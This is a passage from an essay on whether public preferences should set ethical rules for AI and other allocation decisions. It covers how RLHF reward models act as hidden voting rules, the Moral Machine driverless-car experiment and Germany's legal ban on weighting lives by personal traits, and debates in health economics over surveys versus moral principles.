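| 0.2 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 to 1 | 98% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 to 1 | 99.97% |

The starting model also affects the outcome, but only a strong leaning would reverse it. If the starting model favoured the immigrant by 10 to 1, training with a penalty of 0.1 would still produce a system that recommended the native-born patient 85% of the time.

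Wojtowicz and colleagues analyse this kind of training without the penalty stage and show that the resulting model has the same average effect on people's welfare as picking a random labeller for each question and following that person's choice. The immigrant would then get the ventilator 40% of the time. With a penalty of 0.1, this falls to 2%, so the 40 respondents lose most of their influence in the last stage of training. They can also lose it at the start. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects keep only the majority's choice for each pair, so the 40 answers would never reach the reward model.

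The training objective does not distinguish prejudice from taste. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which 60% of labellers like direct answers and 40% like answers with nuanced caveats. The split is the same as in the ventilator example, so the gap in scores is again 0.41, and under the same conditions the trained model gives direct answers 98% of the time. The data record which answer a labeller preferred, but not why. To treat the two cases differently, developers have to add something besides the comparisons, such as instructions to labellers or a rule about which answers are acceptable.

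The 98% figure assumes that the reward model can give each answer any score. Real reward models calculate scores from features that many answers share, so a comparison between two answers also affects the scores of others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple model of this kind can rank two answers in the wrong order even when every labeller agrees on which is better. A real system might therefore recommend the native-born patient more or less than 98% of the time.

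### The hidden Borda count

When there are more than two possible answers, the reward model ranks them like a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option a point each time a voter ranks it above a rival. An option's score is therefore proportional to how often voters prefer it to a randomly chosen rival.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that the best-fitting reward model ranks answers by the share of comparisons they win, provided it has unlimited data and can give each answer any score. The share of comparisons this model predicts each answer will win equals the share the answer actually wins. A higher score always means a higher predicted share, so the scores put the answers in the same order as their actual shares.

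Suppose the hospital's system can also recommend a coin toss. The 60 respondents rank treating the native-born patient first, a coin toss second and treating the immigrant last. The other 40 rank a coin toss first, the immigrant second and the native-born patient last.

| Recommendation | Wins against native-born | Wins against coin toss | Wins against immigrant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the native-born patient | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
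| Toss a coin | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Treat the immigrant | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The coin toss comes first in the Borda count, although 60 of the 100 respondents would rather treat the native-born patient. Borda counts favour options that few people rank last, which in this case helps the immigrant. With equal starting odds and a penalty of 0.1, the trained system would recommend a coin toss about 95% of the time.

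The coin toss would have lost if the 40 had ranked treating the immigrant first and a coin toss second. The averages would then be 60% for the native-born patient, 50% for the coin toss and 40% for the immigrant. Language models often produce the same answer in several wordings, and Halpern and colleagues explain that these near-duplicates can also change the result. If the system in the table's example had produced four versions of the advice to treat the native-born patient, and respondents had no preference among them, each version would win 54% of its comparisons and the coin toss only 52%. The native-born patient would then get the ventilator, even though no respondent had changed their mind.

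If the developers had kept only the majority's choice for each pair, the native-born patient would also have won, by beating each of the other options 60 to 40. The reward model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head votes they win. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) also cites a result that standard training respects majorities if each comparison has a single labeller. The voting rule a reward model follows can thus depend on how developers collect and store the labels.

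Sometimes no set of scores fits the labels. Dong and colleagues give an example in which two-thirds of labellers prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. This can happen even if every labeller is consistent. The Bradley-Terry formula would require A to score ln 2, or about 0.69, above B, B to score the same amount above C, and C to score the same amount above A, which is impossible.

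### What happens to minority views

Two surveys from 2026 describe how this training can fail people with unusual preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes "minority erasure", in which rare but important preferences are lost in averaging, and lists protecting minority values among the field's open problems. Halpern and colleagues describe "preference collapse", in which a model trained hard on a reward gives only a few high-scoring answers and amplifies the majority's views, as in the rise from 60% to 98%.

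Comparisons also hide how strongly people feel. According to Halpern and colleagues, one comparison per labeller cannot distinguish a population that hardly cares from one split between strong, opposing preferences. If the 60 respondents slightly preferred the native-born patient and the 40 were horrified by that choice, the labels would be the same as if nobody minded much. The survey cites evidence that two comparisons per labeller can reveal much more, under certain assumptions about how preferences vary.

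The averaging that Noothigattu and colleagues use has similar problems. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) consider a population of two groups, each with uniform preferences, and show that the smaller group wins a smaller share of disputes when the groups disagree more often. By their formula, a 40% minority prevails in about 37% of disputes if the groups agree on half of all choices, but in only about 26% if they agree on one choice in six.

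Dishonest answers make this worse. Feffer and colleagues show that whatever the minority reports, the majority can misstate its weights so that the average equals the weights it wants. The minority can misreport too, and sometimes the two groups never settle on fixed answers, but whenever they do, the majority wins every dispute.

Wojtowicz and colleagues looked for such losses in the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared language models' answers. They calculated how well each person would do under standard training, under a rule that maximises total satisfaction, and under one designed so that nobody gains by lying. All three left some people worse off than if the model had chosen its answers at random.

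In this research, a minority is a group whose preferences few others share, and it may not be a group that suffers discrimination. The 40 respondents who favoured the immigrant could all be native-born. Giving minority views more weight would help those respondents, but it would equally help a prejudiced 10% in a country where most people were not prejudiced.

### Whether a different voting rule would help

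Developers can change the voting rule by changing the formula that training minimises, and An and Du list several formulas that imitate rules other than Borda. Another proposed rule, the maximal lottery, picks an option at random, with probabilities set so that no other option or mixture of options would beat it on average in a head-to-head vote. Halpern and colleagues report that, among rules that use only anonymous comparisons, it comes close to minimising the worst possible loss of total satisfaction. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest harm floors, which limit how badly the system may serve any one person. With a floor of zero, nobody may do worse than they would under random answers.

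Applied to the original survey, with only the two patients to choose between, these rules give very different results:

| Rule | Chance that the native-born patient gets the ventilator |
|---|---|
| Majority vote, Borda count or Copeland rule | 100% |
| Maximal lottery | 100% |
| Reward model with a penalty of 0.1 | 98% |
| Following a randomly drawn respondent | 60% |
| Harm floor of zero for every respondent | 50% |

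Following a random respondent gives the 40 respondents exactly their share of influence, but the immigrant still has only a 40% chance of getting the ventilator, for no reason except birthplace. The harm floor gives the patients equal chances, but only because it stops either group of respondents from doing worse than under random answers. Suppose 99 respondents wanted to give the only free ventilator to an immigrant and one wanted to leave it unused. If this were the system's only decision, the harm floor would require it to leave the ventilator unused half the time.

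If all 100 respondents favour the native-born patient, every rule in the table gives that patient the ventilator every time, because each rule follows a unanimous preference. Social choice theorists generally regard this as a minimum requirement for a voting rule. Changing the rule shifts influence among people who disagree, but it doesn't protect against a prejudice that everyone shares.

Gârbacea would avoid combining preferences wherever possible by giving each user a model suited to that user. This works when some people like direct answers and others like caveats, because each group can have what it likes without depriving the other. It does not work for deciding who gets a single ventilator. Gârbacea also wants universal safety constraints that no user's preferences can remove, and somebody has to choose those constraints. Wojtowicz and colleagues similarly argue that harm floors and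 voting weights give power to whoever sets them. They add that standard training already sets the weights through the choice of labellers.

### Aggregation rules and standards of rightness

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers should not confuse an aggregation rule, which is a procedure for reaching decisions, with a standard of rightness, which is whatever makes a decision right. Jurors' votes, for example, determine whether a court convicts a defendant, but they do not make the defendant guilty.

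The mistake is easy to make because "preference" can mean several things. Suppose developers ask people whether they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted stories, and most say yes. The answers are good evidence of what people would enjoy, but not of what they would think right after considering the law and the writers' interests. Tan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto in such a case, no matter how many readers disagreed.

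Discrimination raises the same problem. Tan and colleagues warn that if most labellers fail to notice sexually demeaning images or antisemitic tropes, a system trained on their majority judgement will almost certainly cause harm. They suggest choosing labellers from the people the harm would affect most, partly because those people tend to know more about it. Where disagreement is severe, a developer might give all the weight to the person who objects most strongly. A developer who treats votes as evidence can make these changes without denying anyone a right to equal influence.

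Tan and colleagues also question whether developers who use this training are deferring to preferences. Developers usually ask labellers which answer is more helpful, harmless or truthful, not which one they want for themselves, so labellers judge how well an answer meets somebody else's standard. This undermines the claim that developers can avoid imposing values by learning from comparisons, because the questions they ask already reflect values.

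A defender of the preference view can accept the distinction between rules and standards. On the most plausible version of the view, a decision is right if it best satisfies people's preferences about their own lives, and surveys and labels are only evidence of what those preferences are. The main argument for such a standard comes from Harsanyi. Suppose that each person's preferences are consistent enough to represent with a numerical utility, that the AI system's are too, and that the system prefers any option that everyone prefers. Harsanyi proved that the system must then rank options by a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

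U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

This reply deals well with the ventilator case. Like Dworkin's test, it excludes all 100 survey answers, and since the two patients' claims are equal, the system should favour neither. If labellers overlook discrimination, that is a fault in the evidence, not in the standard. The defender can add that anyone who rejects preferences as the standard must propose another, which will impose values on people who do not share them.

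The reply works only if designers stop deferring to what people say about others. Harsanyi's proof does not establish which preferences should count. If people's utilities include a dislike of immigrants, the weighted sum includes it too. Leaving it out is a moral decision that designers cannot make by counting preferences. They would face the same decision even if people were better informed, because, as *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) observes, a fully informed and rational person may still want to harm others.

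Harsanyi's proof does not require giving everyone's preferences equal weight. He defended equal weights separately, by asking what people would choose if they were equally likely to turn out to be anyone. His theorem assumes that everyone has the same beliefs about the future. Russell cites his own work showing that, when people's beliefs differ, the weights should shift towards those whose predictions come true.

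Tan and colleagues would replace aggregate preferences with standards that those affected negotiate for each kind of system and that nobody could reasonably reject. An immigrant could reasonably reject a rule that gave her a worse chance of a ventilator because of where she was born. It is harder to see what reasonable complaint a native-born patient would have against a coin toss. Where people cannot agree, Tan and colleagues suggest using the standards they would hypothetically agree to. But somebody has to decide what those are, and if the designers decide, they again rely on their own judgement of what is fair.

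## Whom a driverless car should spare

Noothigattu and colleagues built their voting system from choices people made on the Moral Machine, a website about driverless cars that cannot avoid a crash. The researchers who ran the site wanted to know what people around the world expect such cars to do, and they found some uncontroversial preferences and some that hardly anyone would defend in public.

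### The Moral Machine experiment

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.6 million decisions by website visitors in 233 countries and territories. The researchers opened the site in June 2016 and later offered it in ten languages. Visitors saw a car that would kill one group if it stayed on course and another if it swerved, and they clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each group had one to five members, drawn from 20 characters that included children, doctors, criminals and pets.

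The dilemmas varied nine factors. The characters could be human or animal, many or few, young or old, male or female, fit or unfit, and of high or low social status. They could also be passengers or pedestrians, the pedestrians could be crossing legally or illegally, and the car might or might not have to swerve to save them. Each session had 13 dilemmas, two focused on each of the first six factors and one entirely random. The other three factors varied at random throughout. About 26 million different dilemmas were possible.

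To separate the factors, the researchers calculated an average marginal component effect for each. This is the probability that visitors spare characters with a trait, minus the probability that they spare characters with the opposite trait, averaged over everything else that varies. The effect for young over old characters was 0.49. When a younger group faces an older one, exactly one survives, so the two probabilities add up to 1. A difference of 0.49 means that visitors saved the younger group about 74.5% of the time and the older group about 25.5%.

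The effect would be 0.49 if every visitor saved the younger group in about three dilemmas out of four. It would also be 0.49 if 49% of visitors always saved the younger group and the other 51% ignored age, saving each group half the time. The figure therefore does not mean that 49% of people favour the young, or that 74.5% do.

The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer and the young over the old. Visitors most often spared the baby, the little girl, the little boy and the pregnant woman. They were 15 percentage points more likely to spare a girl on her own than a single adult. Visitors also favoured women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people, though less strongly. They only slightly preferred sparing pedestrians over passengers and staying on course.

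These averages were similar across groups of visitors. Almost 493,000 people gave details about themselves, and dividing them by age, sex, education, income, politics or religion did not reverse any of the preferences. Countries differed more. The preference for the young was weaker in a cluster of mostly East Asian and Islamic countries, and stronger in a cluster of Latin American countries and places with French influence. In countries with greater economic inequality, visitors were more inclined to save people of high status.

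The visitors chose to take part, so they are not a representative sample of their countries, and the researchers warn policymakers not to treat the results as final. The dilemmas also assumed that the car could tell with certainty who was a child and who would die, which no real car can do.

### Germany's Rule 9 and the law since 2021

A German commission rejected several of these preferences before the researchers published them. The federal transport minister appointed it to write ethical rules for driverless cars, and it delivered them in June 2017 in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving*. Rule 7 puts human life above animal life, as the website's visitors did. Rule 9 forbids any distinction between people based on personal features when an accident is unavoidable. A summary by iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, lists the features as age, gender, and physical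 or mental constitution. Rule 9 leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many.

The ban on personal characteristics became law in 2021. The government proposed it that March in *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, a bill to amend the Road Traffic Act, and the act took effect in July. The act requires a driverless car to have an accident-avoidance system that aims to prevent and reduce harm. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must put human life above all else. If it must choose between human lives, it may not weight them by personal characteristics.

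The government based this on the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and the right to life, without appealing to public opinion. It also said the bill contains a general rule instead of answers to particular dilemmas because no list of dilemmas could be complete.

The *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung*, a 2022 ordinance that parliament last amended in May 2026, still requires driverless cars to follow this rule whenever they weigh up risks and choose a manoeuvre. If a car can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering other people's lives, the ordinance also forbids it to give those other people lower priority. The Federal Motor Transport Authority must withdraw a car's permit if the car stops meeting the legal requirements, but the authority can grant exemptions for trials.

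The rule has had little practical effect so far because there are few driverless cars. According to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the German parliament's research service, manufacturers had not introduced driverless cars on a significant scale by May 2026, and the law allows them only in approved areas.

As worded, the ban does not seem to stop a car from saving the larger of two groups, since the size of a group is not a personal characteristic of anyone in it. It is less clear whether a car may favour pedestrians who cross legally, because the examples in the government's explanation (age, sex, and physical or mental constitution) do not include conduct such as crossing on a red light.

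### The backlash argument

Awad and colleagues wrote that policymakers need not follow the public in favouring children, let alone women, athletes or executives, and did not conclude that the commission was wrong. But they warned that policymakers who give children no special status will have to explain why, and should expect a strong backlash when a car first kills children in such a dilemma. People who object to the ethical rules the cars follow may refuse to buy the cars or to have them on the roads. The researchers argue that agreement among ethicists on the right rules would then be useless.

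Awad, Dsouza and colleagues took a similar position two years later in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (2020), saying that policy experts should settle these trade-offs rather than leave them to a referendum. Experts who know what the public wants can decide whether to accommodate it or prepare a justification for doing something else. Where the experts cannot agree, they may use public preferences as a tie-breaker.

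The same article gives a hypothetical example in which conventional cars kill 100 people and driverless cars would kill 20. If these are yearly figures, a public backlash that delayed driverless cars by one year would lead to 80 more deaths. Programming the cars to favour children would only change which 20 people died. Someone who thinks age is morally irrelevant might still accept that concession to avoid the delay.

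But the same calculation supports any preference that people hold strongly enough. If buyers boycotted cars that did not favour executives or native-born pedestrians, giving in would save the same 80 lives. Dworkin's objection to segregated factories applies here too. The gain would be real, but some people would face a greater risk of death because of what others thought of them. A regulator might still decide that 80 lives justify the concession, but the strength of the buyers' pressure is not evidence that their preference is fair.

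There is also little evidence of how large the backlash would be. Awad and colleagues note that the media covered the first few driverless crashes far more heavily than all the other crashes of the same year. But the website recorded only whom visitors would save, so it doesn't show how angry they would be if a car did otherwise. Someone who clicks to save a child rather than a pensioner may be content with a car that cannot tell them apart. The researchers expect that preferences may change once driverless cars have killed real people.

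### Harris's attack

John Harris, the bioethicist who put forward the fair innings argument, attacked the experiment in *The Immoral Machine* (2019). He accuses the researchers of "breathtakingly reckless assumptions" about morality, the law and what driverless cars can decide. He sets out their argument in four steps:

1. Find out what the public would prefer to happen.
2. Claim that the public accepts these preferences, and persuade owners and manufacturers that the cars have the best solutions.
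3. Treat the public's agreement as a moral licence.
4. Conclude that manufacturers may program cars to spare or condemn people outside them when those people's deaths would save the car and its occupants.

Harris thinks the experiment fails at all four steps. His objection to the third is convincing, because majority approval cannot make it permissible to kill somebody. He discusses the case of Dudley and Stephens, two shipwrecked sailors who killed a cabin boy to save themselves. An English court convicted them of murder in 1884, and a poll in their favour would not have been a defence.

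But the researchers' main argument does not include that step. Awad and colleagues write that the public's preferences should not necessarily be the main arbiter of policy. A regulator who read their results, adopted Rule 9 anyway and prepared a careful explanation would have done everything they recommend, so Harris's objection does not apply to this advice.

Harris's objection does apply to a stronger claim near the end of the researchers' article, where they hope that people will decide as a community what is right or wrong and then make sure that machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences". If the community's decision is enough to settle what cars should do, then public agreement alone licenses the cars' choices, which is what Harris objects to. The researchers also call the three strongest preferences possible building blocks for machine ethics, though they add that policymakers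 may not endorse them.

The fourth step does not match the data. Visitors slightly preferred to save pedestrians over passengers, so even a manufacturer that took the survey as permission to follow public preferences could not use it to justify putting passengers first.

Harris objects more to treating the survey as authoritative than to considering age. His fair innings argument supports saving a child over an 80-year-old, but not a girl over a 35-year-old, though the website's visitors would probably save the girl. If it is right to save the child, that is because the older person has already had a fair share of life, and this reason would hold even if most visitors had chosen to save the older person.

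### When equal treatment is an option

Visitors to the Moral Machine could try to ignore age and status when judging each dilemma, but they could not answer that a car should do so. Bigman and Gray (2020) argue in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that this made people seem to favor unequal treatment more than they do. A survey that forced people to choose between killing black and white pedestrians might well reveal a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wanted racist cars.

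They tested the objection on 2,352 adults in the United States and Britain. One group had to choose, for example, between a car programmed to save women and one programmed to save men, and 87.7% chose to save women. The other group could also answer that the car should treat both equally, and 97.9% did.

The ventilator survey also required its 100 respondents to choose a patient. Some of the 60 who chose the native-born patient might have preferred a coin toss if the survey had offered one.

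Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, who created the Moral Machine, objected to the wording in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. They point out that the first two answers mentioned killing and the third did not. An equally accurate third answer would have been that the car should kill children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much worse.

Bigman and Gray had partly dealt with this in a second study of 843 Americans. The third answer option now said that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. On half of the questions, support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first study. Large majorities still wanted cars to ignore gender, fitness and status, so the wording affects the size of the result but does not fully account for it. In a third study, of 993 Americans, 89.9% would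 rather allow a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people, than one that also considered age, gender and status.

After judging 13 dilemmas, visitors to the Moral Machine could set a slider for each factor to show how much it should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Awad and colleagues analysed the settings of 585,531 people. Equal treatment was the most common setting for sex, fitness and social status, even though visitors had favoured people of high status in the dilemmas. The researchers suspect that those choices reflected an implicit bias that people would not want a car to act on.

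| Possible rule | Forced choices on the website | Sliders on the website | Bigman and Gray's surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save more people | Strong preference | Strong preference | Most common answer |
| Save the young | Strong preference | Strong preference | About 80% for equal treatment |
| Save those who cross legally | Fairly strong preference | Strong preference | 53.1% in favour in the second study |
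| Save people of high status | Clear preference | Equal treatment | 84.7% for equal treatment |
| Save the fit | Weak preference | Equal treatment | 88.8% for equal treatment |
| Save women | Weak preference | Equal treatment | 92.6% for equal treatment |

*The figures for status, fitness and sex come from the second study, and the figure for age from the first.*

The methods give similar results for status, fitness and sex but conflicting ones for age. Bigman and Gray's first study used samples that roughly matched the British and American populations, but it used the wording that made equal treatment sound most attractive. The slider data come from far more people, but they had chosen to visit the site and had just made 13 forced choices. Each slider also started at an estimate based on those choices, which may have discouraged people from moving it to the middle. Neither method establishes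 whether most people want cars to favour children.

Even a unanimous vote for equal treatment would not tell a car which way to steer. A car that ignores age could stay on course, save the larger group or choose at random. On ordinary roads it will more often be distributing small risks, for example by driving closer to a cyclist or closer to a truck. In the example from *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, the 100 people whom conventional cars kill are 80 passengers and 20 cyclists, and there are two programs for driverless cars:

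| | Passengers killed | Cyclists killed | Fall in passenger deaths | Fall in cyclist deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 15 | 5 | 81% | 75% |
| Program B | 1 | 19 | 99% | 5% |

Twenty people die under either program, and neither requires information about anyone's age or sex. Program A seems fairer because both groups benefit about equally, while program B gives cyclists almost none of the gain. The German rule about occupants also appears to count against program B, but Rule 9's ban on using personal features does not, because riding a bicycle is hardly a personal feature in that sense.

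### Three rules from one survey

The website's users tended to prefer saving more people, saving the young and saving executives over homeless people. Few people object to saving more people when the groups are otherwise alike. Ethicists disagree about favoring the young, for the same reasons they disagree about the role of age in health care. Favoring executives is very hard to defend. A utilitarian might argue that they contribute more to society, but a car would have to infer that from a person's appearance, and adopting the rule would signal to homeless people that their lives were worth less.

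The clicks don't show this difference, even when they reveal how strong a preference is. The preferences for sparing the young and for saving more people are both among the three strongest, but the first is far more controversial. A regulator who adopted only the strong preferences would favor children and not executives, but would have no grounds for refusing to favor executives if the public felt strongly about them.

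Agreement between countries is no better as a test, because the preferences for sparing people of high status and for sparing the young both vary from country to country. The link between the preference for high status and economic inequality is a stronger reason to distrust that preference, since it suggests that people absorb it from their society. But respect for the elderly also comes from the surrounding culture, and Awad and colleagues found a weaker preference for the young in countries with collectivist traditions. Calling one of these influences a distortion and the other a legitimate tradition is already a moral judgement.

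Asking people what they think on reflection works best. Most respondents rejected the rule favouring executives, both on the sliders and in Bigman and Gray's surveys, so a regulator who overrode the clicks on this point would be doing what they say they want. But the result depends on what respondents believe. If people in a country openly held that the rich deserve to live more than the poor, their slider answers would favour the executive too.

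## The argument that public attitudes should decide only among morally equivalent options

Asking people what they think on reflection removes only the prejudices they would disown. Another approach is to first exclude the options that are unacceptable on moral grounds, then let the public choose among the rest. The creators of the Moral Machine came close to this when they suggested using public preferences as a tie-breaker where experts cannot agree.

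### The argument in four steps

1. A survey shows what people believe is right, but their believing it does not make it right.
2. Some criteria for choosing between patients are wrong however popular they are.
3. Moral reasoning excludes those criteria but leaves several acceptable options.
4. Where several acceptable options remain, there is a reason to choose the one the public prefers.

The bioethicist Persad (2017), in *Public Preferences About Fairness and the Ethics of Allocating Scarce Medical Interventions*, defends the first three steps. He gives two reasons why a survey cannot settle what is right. First, when slavery was legal in the United States, many people would probably have favored denying scarce medicine to slaves. If popularity made a rule right, they would have been right, and abandoning that view would not have been progress. Second, respondents decide what is fair by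 weighing the considerations themselves, not by checking what other respondents think, so a researcher who treats the survey result as the answer is using a method that none of them used.

Persad still thinks surveys can be useful evidence. If a principle is very unpopular, that is a reason to re-examine it, though a weaker one if people did not form their opinions independently. He would not let a survey of doctors settle the matter either. Doctors know which drugs prevent organ rejection, but who should get an organ is a question of values. Their profession also encourages them to think about their own patients rather than society as a whole.

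Persad rejects outright criteria such as race, gender, religion and national origin. Choosing patients by these traits does no more good than a lottery, and it deepens social divisions and threatens citizens' equal standing. He also rejects selling life-saving treatment to the highest bidder. What patients bid depends on their wealth, and even those with little chance of benefiting will offer all they have, because money is no use to them if they die.

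Many possible systems avoid these faults. In 2009 Persad and two co-authors proposed one, the complete lives system. It aims to save the most lives and the most years of life, gives children and adolescents the highest priority, and gives extra priority for usefulness only to front-line medical workers. Critics have proposed giving very young children more priority, taking quality of life into account, or serving patients in order of arrival. Persad still prefers his own system but accepts that many of these changes would also produce a reasonable system.

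He does not say that the public should choose among the reasonable systems. In health economics, the most direct statement of that conclusion is in *Lifetime QALY prioritarianism in priority setting*, which studies how much extra weight people would give to health gains for those who are worse off over their whole lives. It says it "can be argued" that public judgements should count "only within some narrow confines set by principled arguments". For example, moral theory might establish that gains for worse-off people deserve more weight, and surveys would determine only how much more. The public could then decide to count a year of life for a badly off patient as 1.5 years or as 3, but not as half a year.

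### The median person's trade-off

Alan Williams (2001), in *How economics could extend the scope of ethical discourse*, would let the public decide much more. He complains that ethicists typically conclude that a balance must be struck, but don't say where. An agency that merely lists the principles it has considered could use the same list to justify almost any decision. Williams would measure the balance the public is willing to accept.

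In his example, a community has two equally large groups, one with a life expectancy of 78 years and the other with 73. Option A adds two years for everyone, which leaves a gap of five years. Option B adds four years for the worse-off group and nothing for the other. Researchers then offer the people who choose B less and less attractive versions of it until they switch to A.

The point at which people switch shows how much they care about equality. Suppose someone values a year of life for the worse-off group as much as w years for the better-off group. If B adds x years, they find the options equally good when xw = 2 + 2w, so w = 2/(x − 2).

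| Years that B adds for the worse-off group | Life expectancies under B | Remaining gap | Weight (w) of someone who finds A and B equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78 and 77 | 1 year | 1 |
| 3 | 78 and 76 | 2 years | 2 |
| 2.5 | 78 and 75.5 | 2.5 years | 4 |
| 2 | 78 and 75 | 3 years | No finite weight |

If B adds only two years, the worse-off group gains two years under either option. Anyone who still chooses B would deny the better-off group two years just to narrow the gap.

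Williams would have the agency adopt the median person's view, because that person is always on the winning side in a majority vote. Suppose five people favor weights of 1, 1.3, 2, 4 and 10. Three of them would vote for 2 over any lower weight, and three would vote for it over any higher one.

Williams would repeat the exercise for inequalities between the sexes, social classes, regions and ethnic groups. The median person might well care less about a gap in life expectancy when the worse-off group is an unpopular minority, and under Williams's rule the agency would then give that gap less weight. He discusses a similar worry about capital punishment, which ethicists often cite as a case where the public is obviously wrong. He replies that nobody may disregard a vote just because they disagree with the ethical principle behind it. Dissenters can try to persuade the majority, but until they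 succeed they must put up with the result or move away.

That is a fair answer to someone who thinks the majority gives too much weight to equality and too little to total health, but a poor one to members of the minority, who would lose years of life because of what others think of them. Williams is right that the weights have to come from somewhere, and his method could supply them within limits set by moral reasons. But he also relies on some judgements that no survey provides, since his agency already aims to improve health and reduce inequality before anyone asks the public how to balance the two.

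### Empirical ethics and Hausman's criticism

The health economist Jeff Richardson and his colleague John McKie would also start from what the public wants, but subject it to ethical criticism. In *Empiricism, ethics and orthodox economic theory* (2005), they object that economists impose objectives on the health sector instead of finding out what people's objectives are. They call their alternative "empirical ethics" and consider it both ethically defensible and practical.

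*Achieving Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) in Sub-Saharan Africa (SSA)* describes how Richardson's approach would work. Researchers ask a sample of the population about its values, ethicists criticise the answers, and researchers turn the values into numerical weights. If a value would lead to racism, sexism or other discrimination, the ethicists "launder" it and consult the public again, as many times as necessary. In *The moral relevance of personal characteristics in setting health care priorities*, Olsen, Richardson and colleagues (2003) apply ethical criticism to surveys about patients' personal traits. They look for reasons that would justify the public's views as well as explain them, and consider the causes of a patient's illness and the consequences of treatment. A preference against smokers would probably depend on the causes, and a preference for parents on the consequences.

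Under empirical ethics, a public preference stands unless someone finds a moral fault in it. The four-step argument instead sets limits on moral grounds before anyone counts the public's answers. Both methods exclude a preference for native-born patients, but they could differ over a preference that no ethicist has thought to question, such as one for married patients over single ones.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman had already called empirical ethics "a counsel of despair" in 2000. He argued that moral questions about health are so difficult that officials are tempted to stop thinking about them and ask the public instead. But if administrators, economists, philosophers and theologians are all baffled, he reasoned, members of the public who take the questions seriously must be baffled too. He still takes the public's views seriously, because most adults have a good grasp of their society's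 morality. He compares their moral judgements with native speakers' judgements about which sentences are grammatical, which are material for building a theory but can't replace one.

Hausman's criticism is strong if each question has a right answer that the experts have failed to find, because people who know less are unlikely to find it. It is weaker if several answers are acceptable, as his own comparison with grammar suggests. British English allows both "the team is" and "the team are", and a newspaper that wants to be consistent has to pick one. Further study of grammar will not settle the choice, but readers' preferences might.

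Surveys may also fail to reveal people's views on fairness. Mortimer (2005), in *On the relevance of personal characteristics in setting health priorities*, a comment on Olsen and colleagues' article, points out that a respondent's vote has very little effect. Someone with firm views about fairness may therefore vote with quite different aims. For instance, the 100 people in the ventilator survey knew that nobody would live or die because of their answers, unless the developers had told them otherwise.

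### Walker and Siegel's dilemma

In *Morality and the limits of societal values in health care allocation*, the bioethicists Rebecca Walker and Andrew Siegel (2002) raise a more basic question about counting some public preferences and excluding others. Counting them all would let prejudice influence who gets treatment. But excluding irrational or prejudiced preferences relies on moral principles, and Walker and Siegel ask why the same principles should not determine the whole allocation. If those principles justify overruling the public, it is unclear why anyone needs the public's preferences.

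A principle can exclude some options without ranking the others. For example, a ban on choosing patients by national origin rules out giving priority to native-born patients. It does not determine whether to toss a coin or serve patients in order of arrival, or how many years of life to give up to help the sickest. If other principles do not settle these matters either, it is consistent to follow moral principles and let public preferences decide only what those principles leave open.

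This explains why principles cannot decide everything, but not why the public should decide the rest. Officials could choose among the acceptable options, or a lottery could. Walker and Siegel examine three further justifications, based on representation, presumed consent and democracy. They find problems with each and conclude that nobody has yet made a compelling case.

All three justifications are easy to doubt when the evidence is a survey. Nobody elected the respondents to represent anyone else. A patient who loses priority because of a survey has not consented to it, and it is hard to presume she would. Survey respondents usually are not deciding anything, whereas voters know that they are.

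A better case for the public comes from comparing it with the alternatives. Persad's doubts about doctors apply equally to officials and software developers, who have no special expertise in balancing total health against the needs of the sickest. If moral reasons do not settle the matter, somebody's values must, and the people who pay for a health service and depend on it have a better claim to decide than those who run it or write its software. This favors the public over officials, but not necessarily over a lottery.

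### Three meanings of "morally equivalent"

How much the public gets to decide depends on what makes two options morally equivalent. In the strictest sense, options count as equivalent only if the moral reasons for each are exactly equal. The choice between the two ventilator patients meets this standard because both would benefit equally. Even a slight improvement to one option breaks the tie. If the immigrant could expect to live one week longer than the other patient, a hospital that maximised years of life would have to save her.

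Herlitz (2023) argues in *Toward a Hybrid Theory of How to Allocate Health-related Resources* that many hard choices are not like this. He thinks a health service should give weight to both total health and serious need. In one of his examples, the first of two programmes cures ten people of cancer, each of whom gains 30 years in full health, for a total of 300 QALYs. The second gives 11,000 people a device against short-sightedness, which raises their quality of life by 0.01 for three years each, for a total of 330 QALYs. Counting only QALYs favours the second programme, although the cancer patients need help far more.

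Herlitz then compares two ways of spending a whole budget. Plan A gains 30,000 QALYs and scores 0.5 on a scale of how well it meets serious needs, where 1 is best. Plan B gains 20,000 QALYs and scores 0.7. Suppose neither plan is better. If they were exactly equal, adding a single QALY to plan A would make it better than plan B. But someone who struggled to choose between the plans would hardly think that one extra QALY settled the matter. Herlitz concludes that neither plan is better and that they are not equal. Gaining QALYs and meeting serious needs contribute to a good outcome in such different ways that no common measure ranks every combination of them.

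Need alone can raise the same problem. *Indeterminacy and the principle of need* treats a patient's need as a combination of how far she is from full health and how much treatment would help her. When one patient is much sicker but another would benefit much more, it can be false that either has the greater need and false that their needs are equal.

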